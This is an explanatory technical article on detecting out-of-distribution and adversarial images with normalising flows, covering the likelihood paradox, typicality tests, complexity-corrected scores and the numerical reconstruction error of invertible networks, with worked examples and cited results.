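# Detecting out-of-distribution and adversarial inputs by reconstruction error in normalising flows

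## What is being detected, and what is a normalising flow?

A normalising flow is an invertible neural network that learns the probability density of its training data. It converts an input, such as an image, into a list of numbers of the same length, and because every step can run backwards, it can convert that list back into the image. To detect inputs that do not resemble the training data, researchers send an input through the flow and back, measure how much the result differs from the original, and treat a large difference as a warning. They hope this one measurement will catch both unfamiliar kinds of images and images deliberately altered to fool another network.

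### Why a classifier needs a detector

That other network is usually a classifier, which sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. A classifier for handwritten digits has ten possible answers, and it cannot answer "not a digit". In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. On average, it gave its chosen digit a probability of 91%. Part of the cause is the softmax, the last step of most classifiers, which uses exponentials to turn raw class scores into probabilities, so a small lead in score becomes a large lead in probability. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that classifiers built from the very common ReLU unit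 (which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero) almost always give high-confidence predictions far from their training data.

A detector combines a score, which should be higher for stranger inputs, with a threshold τ. It flags any input whose score exceeds τ, and whoever runs the system decides what happens next (a medical system might pass the case to a doctor). Raising τ gives fewer false alarms but more misses.

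Hendrycks and Gimpel scored inputs by the probability the classifier gave its top class, treating a lower probability as a sign of a stranger input. This works better than the noise example suggests, because strange inputs tend to get somewhat lower probabilities than familiar ones even when both are high. But the method needs labelled training data and can only be as good as the classifier. A flow needs no labels, which is one reason to build the score from a flow instead.

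### Shifted inputs and adversarial inputs

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from another. Natural OOD inputs arise without malicious intent, such as when a hospital buys a new scanner or a user uploads a face to a program that sorts animals. Researchers usually imitate such shifts by using a second dataset. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-Based Penalty*, Osada, Takahashi and colleagues (2022) trained a flow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and then tested it on celebrity faces, bedrooms, towers and random noise.

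Adversarial examples come from an opponent. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes the opponent's task as taking an input that belongs to one class and finding another input very close to it that the classifier puts in a different class. The tests measure closeness in two ways. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single coordinate, and the L2 distance is the ordinary Euclidean distance. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3072 numbers, which we can scale to run from 0 to 1. Changing every number by 2/256 gives an L∞ distance of about 0.008 and an L2 distance of about 0.43. Changing just one number by 0.43 gives the same L2 distance, but the L∞ distance rises to 0.43. An attack's budget is the largest distance the rules allow.

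Two attacks serve as standard test tools:

- Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeatedly nudges every pixel value in the direction that increases the classifier's error, and after each step pulls the image back inside the budget, here an L∞ one.
- The Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack, from Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), in its L2 form looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier prefer a wrong class by a chosen margin, the "confidence".

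PGD is old for this field, but *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences. PGD and CW are both highly effective against an undefended classifier. The CIFAR-10 classifier that Osada and colleagues attacked was right on 95.9% of ordinary test images. It was right on only 57 of 1024 images under PGD with a budget of 2/256, and on none under PGD with a budget of 8/256 or under CW at confidence 0 or 10.

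A person would easily notice a bedroom among images of animals and vehicles, but a PGD image with a small budget looks like any other photograph. A detector could easily work on one kind of input and be useless on the other. Osada and colleagues point out that the two lines of research developed separately and that few papers had tested a detector on both. The attacks in these tests were designed to fool only the classifier, not to evade the detector.

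### Grading a detector

Each threshold gives a different mix of misses and false alarms, so papers usually report metrics that cover all thresholds. The most common is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of OOD inputs caught against the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged as the threshold varies. The area is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution one, so random guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector gives 100%.

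An AUROC well below 50% means that the detector ranks inputs the wrong way round. The top-class-probability score had an AUROC of 0.0% on Osada and colleagues' stronger PGD images from CIFAR-10, because the attack had made the classifier more confident about the doctored images than about the real ones.

The second figure is AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags. Suppose two detectors each rank three OOD and three normal inputs:

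| Detector | Ranking, highest score first | AUROC | AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | OOD, OOD, normal, normal, normal, OOD | 67% | 83% |
| B | normal, OOD, OOD, OOD, normal, normal | 67% | 64% |

There are nine ways to pair an OOD input with a normal one, and each detector orders six of them correctly, so both have the same AUROC. AUPR here is the average of the precision measured at each OOD input, going down the list. Detector A gives 1/1, 2/2 and 3/6, which average 83%. Detector B gives 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, which average 64%, because it ranks a normal input first and this lowers the precision at every OOD input below. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, proved more generally that correcting a misordered pair of neighbours raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises AUPR more when the pair is nearer the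 top. They also showed that the popular advice to prefer AUPR whenever one class is rare has no general justification; the choice depends on which mistakes matter most.

AUPR is also easy to misread because its chance level varies. A random detector's AUPR roughly equals the proportion of positives in the test, so the score means little until one knows which class counts as positive. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a detector on MNIST digits against a pool of other images and noise, and it reached an AUROC of 91%. Its AUPR was 98% with the OOD images as positives and 76% with the digits as positives, but these two scores aren't directly comparable because their chance levels were 80% and 20% respectively.

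Osada and colleagues used 1024 images of each kind, so random guessing would score 50% on both measures. Real traffic is rarely so balanced. If a detector catches 90% of OOD inputs and wrongly flags 5% of normal ones, about 95% of its alarms are genuine in a balanced test. If only one input in a thousand is OOD, fewer than 2% of its alarms are genuine, although its AUROC is the same.

### How a flow computes a density

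Write x for the input, f for the flow and z = f(x) for the output, which researchers call the latent vector. Both x and z have d coordinates. The designer fixes the distribution of z in advance, usually as a standard Gaussian: independent bell curves, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Training then adjusts f until the training data, once mapped, look like draws from that Gaussian. The density the flow assigns to an input follows from the change-of-variables formula:

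log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det J_f(x)|

Here J_f(x) is the Jacobian, the d × d matrix of derivatives of every latent coordinate with respect to every input coordinate. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which f scales a tiny volume around x. For a one-dimensional example, let f(x) = 2x. f doubles the length of a short interval around x, but the probability inside the interval stays the same, so the density at x is twice the density at z. The formula therefore adds log 2 to the log-density at z.

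Training raises the average of log p(x) over the training data. The Gaussian term is largest at the origin, so maximising it alone would make f shrink all the data towards that point. The log-determinant term prevents this, because shrinking the data that much makes the determinant tiny and its logarithm hugely negative.

The difficulty is cost. For a CIFAR-10 image the Jacobian has more than nine million entries, and the determinant of a general matrix that size is far too slow to compute at every training step. Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio (2016), in *Density estimation using Real NVP*, got round this with the affine coupling layer. It splits its input into two parts, leaves the first alone, and uses it to decide how to scale and shift the second:

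y₁ = x₁
y₂ = x₂ · exp(s(x₁)) + t(x₁)

The functions s and t are ordinary neural networks. Suppose the input is x = (0.5, 2) and the networks return s = log 2 and t = −3 for x₁ = 0.5. The scale factor is exp(log 2) = 2, so y₂ = 2 × 2 − 3 = 1, and the output is (0.5, 1).

The inverse starts from (0.5, 1). The first number is unchanged, so s and t again give log 2 and −3. Undoing the shift and then the scaling gives (1 + 3) / 2 = 2, which recovers (0.5, 2). None of this requires inverting s or t, so they can be as complicated as needed.

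The determinant is also easy to compute. Changing x₂ has no effect on y₁, so the upper right entry of the Jacobian is zero. The matrix is therefore triangular, and its determinant is the product of its diagonal entries, 1 × 2 = 2. If this single layer were the whole flow, z would be (0.5, 1), with a Gaussian log-density of about −2.46. Adding log 2 ≈ 0.69 gives log p(x) ≈ −1.77.

A single layer can do little because it leaves half its input unchanged, so Dinh and colleagues stacked many layers and alternated which half each one changes. The log-determinant of the whole stack is the sum of the layers' log-determinants.

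Most tests of flow-based detection use Glow, a flow of this family developed at OpenAI (Kingma and Dhariwal, 2018). Each of its steps rescales the colour channels (or, deeper in the network, the feature channels), mixes them with a learned invertible matrix, and applies a coupling layer. The mixing replaces the fixed reshuffling of earlier flows, so training determines how information moves between the halves. The Glow that Osada and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 had 32 steps at each of three levels, 96 in all. For 224 × 224 pixel images from ILSVRC2012, a large photograph collection, they needed 64 steps at each of five levels.

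On images, a flow often assigns higher log p(x) to OOD inputs than to its training data, so the simplest detector, which flags inputs with low log p(x), often misses them. Reconstruction error is an attempt to get a more useful detection score from the same network.

### The data manifold and two kinds of reconstruction error

Dots scattered along a curve on a sheet of paper each have two coordinates, but anyone who knows the curve can locate a dot with one number, its distance along the curve. According to the manifold hypothesis, real data similarly lie on or near a surface, called the data manifold, that has far fewer dimensions than the data have coordinates. Photographs make this plausible, because 3072 pixel values picked at random produce static and practically never a picture of anything. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) draw the same contrast in *Machine Learning*, their review for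 particle physicists.

An input can be very near the data and still be off the manifold, like a dot a millimetre to one side of a curve. Osada and colleagues expect most adversarial examples to be near the manifold but off it, though they accept that an attacker can also construct ones that stay on it.

An ordinary flow has no representation of the curve. Its Gaussian fills the whole latent space, so its density covers the whole sheet. At best, it can concentrate most of that density in a thin band along the dots. Brehmer and Cranmer (2020) pointed out this limitation in *Flows for simultaneous manifold learning and density estimation* and designed a flow that learns the surface explicitly.

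Both groups detect strange inputs by "reconstruction error", but they mean different things by it. Osada and colleagues start from the distance between x and f⁻¹(f(x)), the input after it has been mapped to latent space and back. This is the round-trip error. In exact arithmetic it is zero for every input, as it was for (0.5, 2) above, and it arises only because computers round numbers. Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020) found in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks* that common flow designs can magnify the rounding until they are no longer invertible in practice. Brehmer and Cranmer instead divide the latent coordinates into a group u, which gives a point's position on the surface, and a group v, which gives how far the point is from it. They set v to zero, map back, and measure how far the point has moved. This is the projection error, and exact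 arithmetic would not remove it. In the worked example, let the first latent number be u and the second v. The latent vector (0.5, 1) becomes (0.5, 0), which maps back to (0.5, 1.5), so the projection error is 0.5. The points with v = 0 form a curve in the plane, and (0.5, 1.5) is the point on it that this flow pairs with (0.5, 2), though not necessarily the nearest one.

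## Why not flag the inputs to which a flow gives low likelihood?

In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994), Christopher Bishop proposed pairing a classifier with a second model that estimates the density of the training inputs. The system makes no prediction for an input with low estimated density, because the classifier probably saw too few similar examples in training to classify it correctly. A normalising flow seems ideal as the second model because it can exactly compute log p(x), the log of its estimated density at an input x. Researchers usually call log p(x) the input's log-likelihood, or loosely its likelihood.

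In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this idea and found that it can fail badly. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and then gave it SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Glow gave the house numbers higher likelihood, averaging 2.389 bits per dimension against 3.464 for CIFAR-10 test images. Bits per dimension is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of coordinates, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. Over 3072 coordinates, the gap of about 1.1 bits per dimension adds up to about 3300 bits, each of which doubles the density.

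Other pairs of datasets gave the same result. A flow trained on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing thumbnails, averaged 2.958 on unseen clothing and 1.833 on MNIST digits. A flow trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, gave house numbers a higher likelihood than faces. Two other kinds of generative model also gave house numbers the higher likelihood when trained on CIFAR-10: PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time, and the variational autoencoder, which compresses an image and rebuilds it. Researchers call this the likelihood paradox.

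Flagging high likelihoods instead doesn't solve the problem. In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) found that flagging low likelihoods gave an AUROC of 5.5% for a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN. Reversing the rule would raise that to 94.5%. But for a Glow trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, flagging low likelihoods gave 99.1%, so the reversed rule would give 0.9%. Someone who doesn't know what the anomalies will look like can't tell which rule to use.

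### Predictable pixels and simple images

Nalisnick and colleagues separated the two terms of log p(x) and found that the Gaussian term was slightly lower for house numbers, as it should be, but the log-determinant was much higher. This suggested that the log-determinant was the cause, so they trained a version of Glow whose log-determinant is the same for every input. House numbers still had higher likelihoods. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained flows made almost no difference either.

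"Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?" attributes the higher likelihood of SVHN under flows trained on CIFAR-10 to SVHN "sitting inside of" CIFAR-10, meaning that the two datasets have similar average pixel values but SVHN varies less around them. For a constant-determinant flow, a second-order approximation of log p(x) predicts that a dataset with the same mean and a smaller variance will get the higher likelihood, whatever weights the flow has learned. As predicted, making images greyer, which shrinks their variance, raised their likelihood. The approximation is crude, though, and the derivation does not cover ordinary Glow.

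Kirichenko and colleagues looked for the cause in the coupling layers, which use the first half of their input to shift and scale the second. Training favours large scale factors because they raise the log-determinant. But a large factor also pushes the latent coordinates away from zero, which lowers the Gaussian density, unless the shift has already cancelled most of the second half's value. So a layer raises the likelihood most when it can predict the second half from the first.

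If the prediction for one pixel is wrong by 0.01, multiplying that error by 50 gives 0.5, which lowers the Gaussian term by ½ × 0.5² ≈ 0.13 and raises the log-determinant by log 50 ≈ 3.9. If the prediction is wrong by 0.1, the same factor gives 5, which lowers the Gaussian term by 12.5, more than the log-determinant rises.

Many coupling layers split an image in a checkerboard pattern, so each hidden pixel has visible neighbours. Neighbouring pixels have similar colours in almost any picture, so a flow that has learned to predict pixels from their neighbours in images of clothing can also do so in images of digits. The researchers saw this when they displayed the layers' predictions. House numbers have large patches of a single colour, which makes them easier to predict than most CIFAR-10 photographs.

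They then tried to block the shortcut. When each layer had to predict the bottom half of an image from the top half, or the reverse, the first layer's predictions were poor, but later layers reconstructed even unfamiliar digits almost perfectly. The first layer had encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, where the second could use it. Two further changes made this harder: a longer cycle of masks, and a narrow bottleneck in the networks that compute the shift and scale. On FashionMNIST, both changes gave the digits lower likelihood than the clothing. On CelebA, they mostly closed the gap with SVHN, although the house numbers still had slightly higher likelihood with the bottleneck. This is stronger evidence than the pictures alone, because changing the suspected mechanism changed the ranking. The mechanism can't be the whole explanation, since PixelCNN has no coupling layers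 and also shows the paradox.

A more general explanation is that simpler images get higher likelihoods. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, ranked a dozen datasets by the likelihood that a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 gave them. Images of a single colour ranked highest and random noise ranked lowest. When they averaged the pixels of noise images over larger and larger blocks, the likelihood rose at each step. They measured complexity by the size of each image after lossless compression. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and likelihood was below −0.9. With a correlation that strong, compressed size would detect anomalies about as well as the trained model's likelihood, without any training on CIFAR-10.

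Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, examined the effect in latent space. They blurred CIFAR-10 images or added noise to them, then ran the results through five flow architectures. Simpler images landed nearer the origin, where the Gaussian density is highest. In the three architectures whose log-determinant can vary with the input, the log-determinant was also higher for simpler images. They propose an inequality linking complexity to latent density, but they can derive it analytically only for data that follow a simple Gaussian, so for photographs it is an empirical finding.

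### Would a perfect density model help?

Kirichenko and colleagues proved that fitting the training data well does not guarantee that a flow will give low likelihood to out-of-distribution images. Given any bounded density and a finite training set, tiny balls around the training points contain very little probability, so one can leave the density inside them unchanged and move probability from elsewhere to any finite set of out-of-distribution images. The new density fits the training data exactly as well as the old one, and it can be as high as one likes at those images. The architecture and the training procedure determine which of these densities the flow learns.

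They also checked that flows can separate datasets by training one to give CIFAR-10 a high likelihood and CelebA a low one. The flow did this, but it gave SVHN about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10, so training it to reject one kind of anomaly didn't make it reject others.

Even a model that knows the true distribution can rank inputs wrongly. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, work from an identity that Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem published in 2022. Let P be the training distribution, Q the distribution of the anomalies and M the model. The entropy H is the average of −log density under a distribution's own density, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence KL measures the mismatch between two distributions and is never negative. Then

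average log-likelihood on P − average log-likelihood on Q = KL(Q‖M) − KL(P‖M) + H(Q) − H(P)

Bishop's rule requires the left side to be positive. A perfect model helps by making KL(P‖M) zero, but if the anomalies have much lower entropy than the training data, H(Q) − H(P) can still make the total negative. For example, if the training data follow a standard Gaussian in 3072 dimensions, the log-density at the origin exceeds the average log-density of the Gaussian's own samples by d/2 = 1536. A perfect model would therefore assign far higher likelihood to anomalies bunched around the origin than to normal data.

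Le Lan and Dinh reached a similar conclusion in *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2021). Which of two inputs has the lower density can depend on the choice of coordinates. For example, let x lie between 0 and 1 with density 2x, so that x = 0.9 has density 1.8 and x = 0.5 has density 1. If we record y = x⁴ instead, we lose no information, but by the change-of-variables formula the density of y is 1/(2x²), which is about 0.6 for the first point and 2 for the second. Both densities are correct, but the second point has the lower density under x and the first has the lower density under y. Pixel values are the usual coordinates for images, but probability theory gives no reason to prefer them.

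A flow trained on CIFAR-10 gives house numbers high density but never generates anything like one. Density is probability per unit of volume, so a region of very high density can contain almost no probability if its volume is small enough. Suppose ordinary images fill a region of volume 1 with density 1, and strange images fill a region of volume 10⁻¹⁰ with a total probability of 10⁻⁶. The strange images have a density of 10,000, but only about one sample in a million would be strange. *A geometric explanation of the likelihood OOD detection paradox* (Kamkari et al., 2024) builds on this geometry by combining the likelihood with an estimate of local intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which data can vary around a point.

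These accounts overlap a good deal, because an image with large flat patches has predictable pixels, compresses well and can vary in few directions. An experiment that shows one of these properties raising the likelihood therefore usually can't rule out the others. In all of these accounts, the likelihood depends on how simple an image is as well as how familiar it is.

### The typical set

If anomalies can have too high a likelihood as well as too low a one, perhaps a detector should ask whether the likelihood is normal. The typical set of a distribution makes this precise: it contains the points whose −log density is within a small margin ε of the entropy. For a standard Gaussian in d dimensions,

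−log p(z) = (d/2) log 2π + ½‖z‖²

Each squared coordinate averages 1, so ‖z‖² averages d and the entropy is (d/2) log 2π + d/2. Subtracting one from the other, the condition for belonging to the typical set becomes

½ |‖z‖² − d| ≤ ε

Most draws z from a standard Gaussian in d dimensions lie in a thin shell around the origin with radius close to √d. Each squared coordinate has a variance of 2, so ‖z‖² has a standard deviation of √(2d), which is small compared with its mean of d. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55.4, and about 95% of draws have a norm between 54.0 and 56.8. The density is highest at the origin, but the region near it has so little volume that samples practically never land there.

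The latent typicality test therefore scores an input by |‖z‖ − √d|, its distance from the shell. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, used it as a baseline for Glow trained on CIFAR-10. Compared with likelihood, it raised the AUROC on SVHN from 7.5% to 74.4% but lowered it on CelebA from 75.6% to 22.9%. It failed partly because the flow had not learned to map the data onto the shell. The mean norms of CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA were all between 42 and 54, below √d ≈ 55.4. An unfamiliar dataset whose norms are closer to √d than those of the training data will look more normal than the training data.

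Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) avoided this in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* by applying the definition to the whole likelihood. They averaged −log p(x) over a batch of inputs and compared it with the average over the training set. With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 and a false alarm rate of about 1%, their test flagged 42% of SVHN batches of two and every batch of ten. The latent shell test flagged 9% of the batches of two and 19% of the batches of ten.

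Testing batches is easier than testing single images because averaging removes most of the variation between images, but in a real system we rarely know that the next ten inputs come from the same source. The batch test also cannot distinguish two datasets that have the same average likelihood. It flagged only about 20% of batches from CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs in a hundred classes, even with 150 images in each batch. For a flow trained on CelebA, the average likelihood of CIFAR-10 images was closer to the training average than the average for unseen faces was.

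In latent space, a coincidence of the same kind can hide a single image. Osada and colleagues, in their 2024 paper, found that both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images landed close to 55.4, and the shell test scored 47.9% on the pair. They suggest that unfamiliarity pushes an image outwards while simplicity pulls it inwards, and that for SVHN the two happen to cancel. Their noise images make this plausible. These start as random pixels and become simpler as the researchers average them over larger blocks:

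| Block width in pixels | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the shell test | 100% | 57.3% | 36.9% | 91.7% | 96.4% | 99.97% |

The shell test easily detects the most complex images and the simplest, flat-coloured ones. As complexity falls, images move towards the origin, and the test can't detect those of intermediate complexity that lie on the shell. The flow affects which datasets lie there. Choi and colleagues found SVHN inside the CIFAR-10 shell, and Kim and Yoon's shell test, which used a newer flow called ResFlow, scored 93.4% on the same pair.

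A better-trained flow would not remove the blind spot, because the test depends only on the length of z. The five-dimensional latent vector [√5, 0, 0, 0, 0] has norm √5, so its score is |√5 − √5| = 0, the most normal score possible. The vector [1, 1, 1, 1, 1] has the same score and the same Gaussian density. In five dimensions the first vector isn't very unusual, since a Gaussian coordinate falls outside ±√5 about 2.5% of the time. In 3072 dimensions the equivalent vector has one coordinate at 55.4 and the rest at zero, and it still scores zero even though a standard Gaussian would essentially never produce a coordinate that large.

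In practice, the arrangement of a latent vector's coordinates can carry information that its norm does not. Kirichenko and colleagues displayed latent vectors as images and could recognise the edges of the original picture in them, most clearly for unfamiliar inputs. In a Gaussian sample the coordinates would be independent, so no outline would appear. Shuffling the coordinates would destroy the outline without changing the norm.

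### Corrections to the likelihood

Another approach keeps the likelihood and subtracts whatever is misleading about it. Serrà and colleagues use

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

where both terms are in bits per dimension and L(x) is the compressed size of the image. A high S marks an anomaly. Suppose a compressor needs 4.5 bits per dimension for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 2.0 for a house number. With the average likelihoods that Nalisnick and colleagues measured, the photograph scores 3.46 − 4.5 = −1.04 and the house number 2.39 − 2.0 = 0.39, which is the right order. One can read the compressor as a second, general-purpose model of images. The score then asks how much better the flow describes the input than a model that knows nothing about the training data.

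Other likelihood ratios use a trained model as the second model. Ren and colleagues (2019) trained theirs on corrupted inputs so that it would capture only the background, and Schirrmeister and colleagues (2020) compared the flow with a more general model of images. Choi and colleagues instead trained five flows and used the Watanabe-Akaike information criterion (WAIC), which subtracts the variance of the log-likelihood across the five flows from its average, so an input is more likely to be flagged if its log-likelihood varies widely between flows.

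The table gives AUROCs in per cent for models trained on CIFAR-10. The first number in each cell is for SVHN and the second for CelebA.

| Score | Choi and colleagues | Serrà and colleagues | Osada and colleagues, 2024 | Kim and Yoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 7.5 / 75.6 | 8.3 / 62.1 | – | 2.6 / 63.5 |
| Distance from the shell | 74.4 / 22.9 | – | 47.9 / 89.5 | 93.4 / 37.8 |
| Complexity correction | – | 95.0 / 86.3 | 94.1 / 52.8 | 79.4 / 62.5 |
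| WAIC | 100 / 99.7 | – | 74.8 / 34.0 | – |

Likelihood fails in much the same way everywhere, but results for the methods meant to fix it vary widely between laboratories. WAIC is near perfect in the original paper and worse than chance on CelebA in the later one. Nalisnick and colleagues also reported in their typicality paper that they couldn't reproduce its performance. Choi and colleagues were themselves puzzled that it worked, since it misses the same inputs as likelihood in a simple Gaussian example.

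The complexity correction is reliable on SVHN, the case that inspired it, but much less so elsewhere. With Glow it raised the AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 58.2% to 73.6%, but even CIFAR-10's test images scored 61.8% against the training images, where 50% would be ideal. Some of the improvement on CIFAR-100 may therefore come from distinguishing training images from unseen ones. When Osada and colleagues (2024) trained on SVHN, the corrected score's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was only 8.1%. Kim and Yoon report 99.1% with the same training and test datasets but a different flow.

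The same 2024 study tested the two trained ratios. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, the background ratio scored below 60% on eleven of twelve anomaly datasets, while the general-model ratio stayed above 60% on all twelve. The study's own method replaced the subtraction with a small density model fitted to pairs of numbers, an image's complexity and the log-density of its latent vector, and flagged unusual pairs. With ResFlow, this method scored at least 91.9% on all twelve datasets. Complexity alone couldn't separate CIFAR-10 from CelebA, and latent density alone couldn't separate it from SVHN, but the pair separated it from both. The method still doesn't work in every case, as the version trained on SVHN scored below 60% on photographs of towers.

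### The 2026 repairs

Kim and Yoon start from the entropy identity above. If the anomalies have too little entropy, one can add some in the form of random noise. They first did this with knowledge of the answer, adding noise only to SVHN images, and a standard deviation of about 0.01 was enough to bring the AUROC close to 100%. A real detector doesn't know which images to disturb, so their method, Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation (SPEM), makes a guess:

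1. A separate network, trained beforehand on the ImageNet photograph collection, turns every training image into a list of features, which the detector stores.
2. For a new image, the detector finds λ, the highest cosine similarity between its features and any stored list.
3. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.4 × (1 − λ), so less familiar images receive more noise.
4. It computes the flow's likelihood for the noisy image and flags low values.

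With a flow trained on CIFAR-10, SPEM raised the AUROC on SVHN from 2.6% to 99.2%, and on CelebA from 63.5% to 98.3%. But λ alone, without a flow, scored 99.5% and 98.9%. Across ten pairs of datasets, SPEM beat λ once, by 0.03 percentage points. Kim and Yoon also tried giving the flow only the noise, without the image, and this did about as well as the full method. In that version the flow can only measure the strength of the noise, which λ sets.

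They argue that the flow helps when similarity is a weaker guide. To show this, they drew λ at random so that it separated normal from strange inputs only about 76% of the time, and SPEM then reached 78% to 82%. However, the flow in this test was trained on SVHN, and its likelihood alone scores above 99% on the same three pairs, so adding the random λ made the detector much worse.

In *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined the path an input takes to its latent vector. A continuous flow moves a point gradually along a path, and a neural network gives the point's velocity at each moment. They used F5-TTS, a speech-generation model whose training encourages straight paths between noise and speech. They reasoned that a mispronounced sound might follow a more crooked path, and tested this on recordings of 78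 children, scoring one speech sound at a time with the rest of the recording as context.

Likelihood separated correct from incorrect sounds with an AUROC of 64.1%, or 66.8% when compared with the likelihood under a second condition. The straightness of the path, measured by the cosine between the direction travelled so far and the overall direction, was near chance by itself at 51.6% but reached 73.8% in the same kind of comparison. The shell test scored only 39.1%. Straightness was therefore a better signal than likelihood when each was compared across conditions, but it was not competitive with a method based on speech recognition, which reached 91.5%. This experiment doesn't show whether the advantage of straightness over likelihood would carry over to images.

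### What the score has to keep

An invertible flow preserves all the information in x when it maps x to z, but a detector that reduces the 3072 latent coordinates to their norm discards the direction of z. The full likelihood adds only the log-determinant, which depends on the product of the local stretch factors and not on their individual values. Suppose a flow leaves all lengths unchanged around one input, but around another it stretches one direction by a factor of 1000 and shrinks a second by the same factor. The determinant is 1 in both cases, so if the two latent vectors have equal norms, the two inputs get identical likelihoods. Yet when the flow is inverted near the second input, a tiny error along the shrunken direction grows a thousandfold. A better score has to depend on the position of z as well as its length, and on the individual stretch factors as well as their product.

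## How can an invertible model fail to reconstruct its input?

A flow's reconstruction error starts as rounding error. Single precision, a common number format for neural networks, keeps about seven significant digits. An error in the seventh digit of a pixel value is invisible unless the inverse magnifies it. If the inverse magnifies it enough, the flow returns a visibly broken image or numbers too large for the computer to store. Behrmann and colleagues call this an exploding inverse.

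### A bound on the round-trip error

Let z = f(x) be the exact latent vector of an input x. The computer returns z + δz, where δz is the total effect of rounding on the way to latent space. Suppose for now that the computer could evaluate the inverse exactly. It would return x′ = f⁻¹(z + δz) instead of x = f⁻¹(z). The Lipschitz constant Lip(f⁻¹) is the largest factor by which the inverse can stretch the distance between two points, so

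‖x − x′‖ = ‖f⁻¹(z) − f⁻¹(z + δz)‖ ≤ Lip(f⁻¹) · ‖δz‖

In reality the inverse pass rounds too. Let δx be its total effect on the output, so that the computer returns x″ = x′ + δx. The distance from x to x″ is at most the distance from x to x′ plus the distance from x′ to x″, which gives

round-trip error = ‖x − x″‖ ≤ Lip(f⁻¹) · ‖δz‖ + ‖δx‖

In a deep flow δx can itself be large, because the later steps of the inverse magnify the rounding of the earlier ones.

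This is only an upper bound. When a flow stretches one direction by a factor of 1000 and shrinks another by the same factor, a rounding error of 10⁻⁷ in z becomes 10⁻⁴ in the reconstruction if it lies along the shrunken direction, but 10⁻¹⁰ if it lies along the stretched one. The Lipschitz constant also describes the worst place in the whole space, which may be far from the input. A reconstruction can therefore be accurate even when the constant is large. Behrmann and colleagues say that δz and δx are hard to quantify for a deep network, and they use the bound to compare designs rather than to predict errors.

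### Eight layers are enough

Their illustration is a coupling layer that acts on two numbers. It keeps x₁, multiplies x₂ by 0.1 and adds 0.123456789. Repeatedly applying the layer to (1, 1) takes x₂ from 1 to 0.22346, 0.14580, 0.13804 and so on, towards 0.13717, which the layer leaves unchanged. Only the distance from this limit still depends on the original x₂, and that distance starts at 0.863 and shrinks tenfold with each application.

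Between 0.125 and 0.25, neighbouring single-precision numbers are 2⁻²⁶ apart, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. Storing the final x₂ can therefore shift it by half that gap, 7.5 × 10⁻⁹, and the inverse multiplies this shift by ten for every layer it undoes:

| Layers | Trace of the input left in x₂ | Possible error after inversion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0086 | 0.00000075 |
| 4 | 0.000086 | 0.000075 |
| 6 | 0.00000086 | 0.0075 |
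| 7 | 0.000000086 | 0.075 |
| 8 | 0.0000000086 | 0.75 |

At eight layers the trace is smaller than the gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers, and the reconstruction error can be almost as large as the input. Double precision keeps about sixteen digits, which only delays the failure until about the seventeenth layer.

If the layer adds 0.123456789 without the scaling, nothing shrinks. After a hundred layers x₂ is about 13.3, and the rounding errors only add up, to less than 0.0001 over the whole round trip. Real flows with scaling can still be inverted accurately with many more than eight layers, because their layers act on different coordinates in turn and training discourages them from shrinking the data repeatedly.

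### Which layers have a bounded inverse?

An additive coupling layer computes y₂ = x₂ + t(x₁) and leaves x₁ unchanged. Its Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and the derivatives of t below them, so neither the layer nor its inverse can stretch a distance by more than a factor of 1 + Lip(t), where Lip(t) is the Lipschitz constant of t. This bound holds for all inputs, including out-of-distribution ones.

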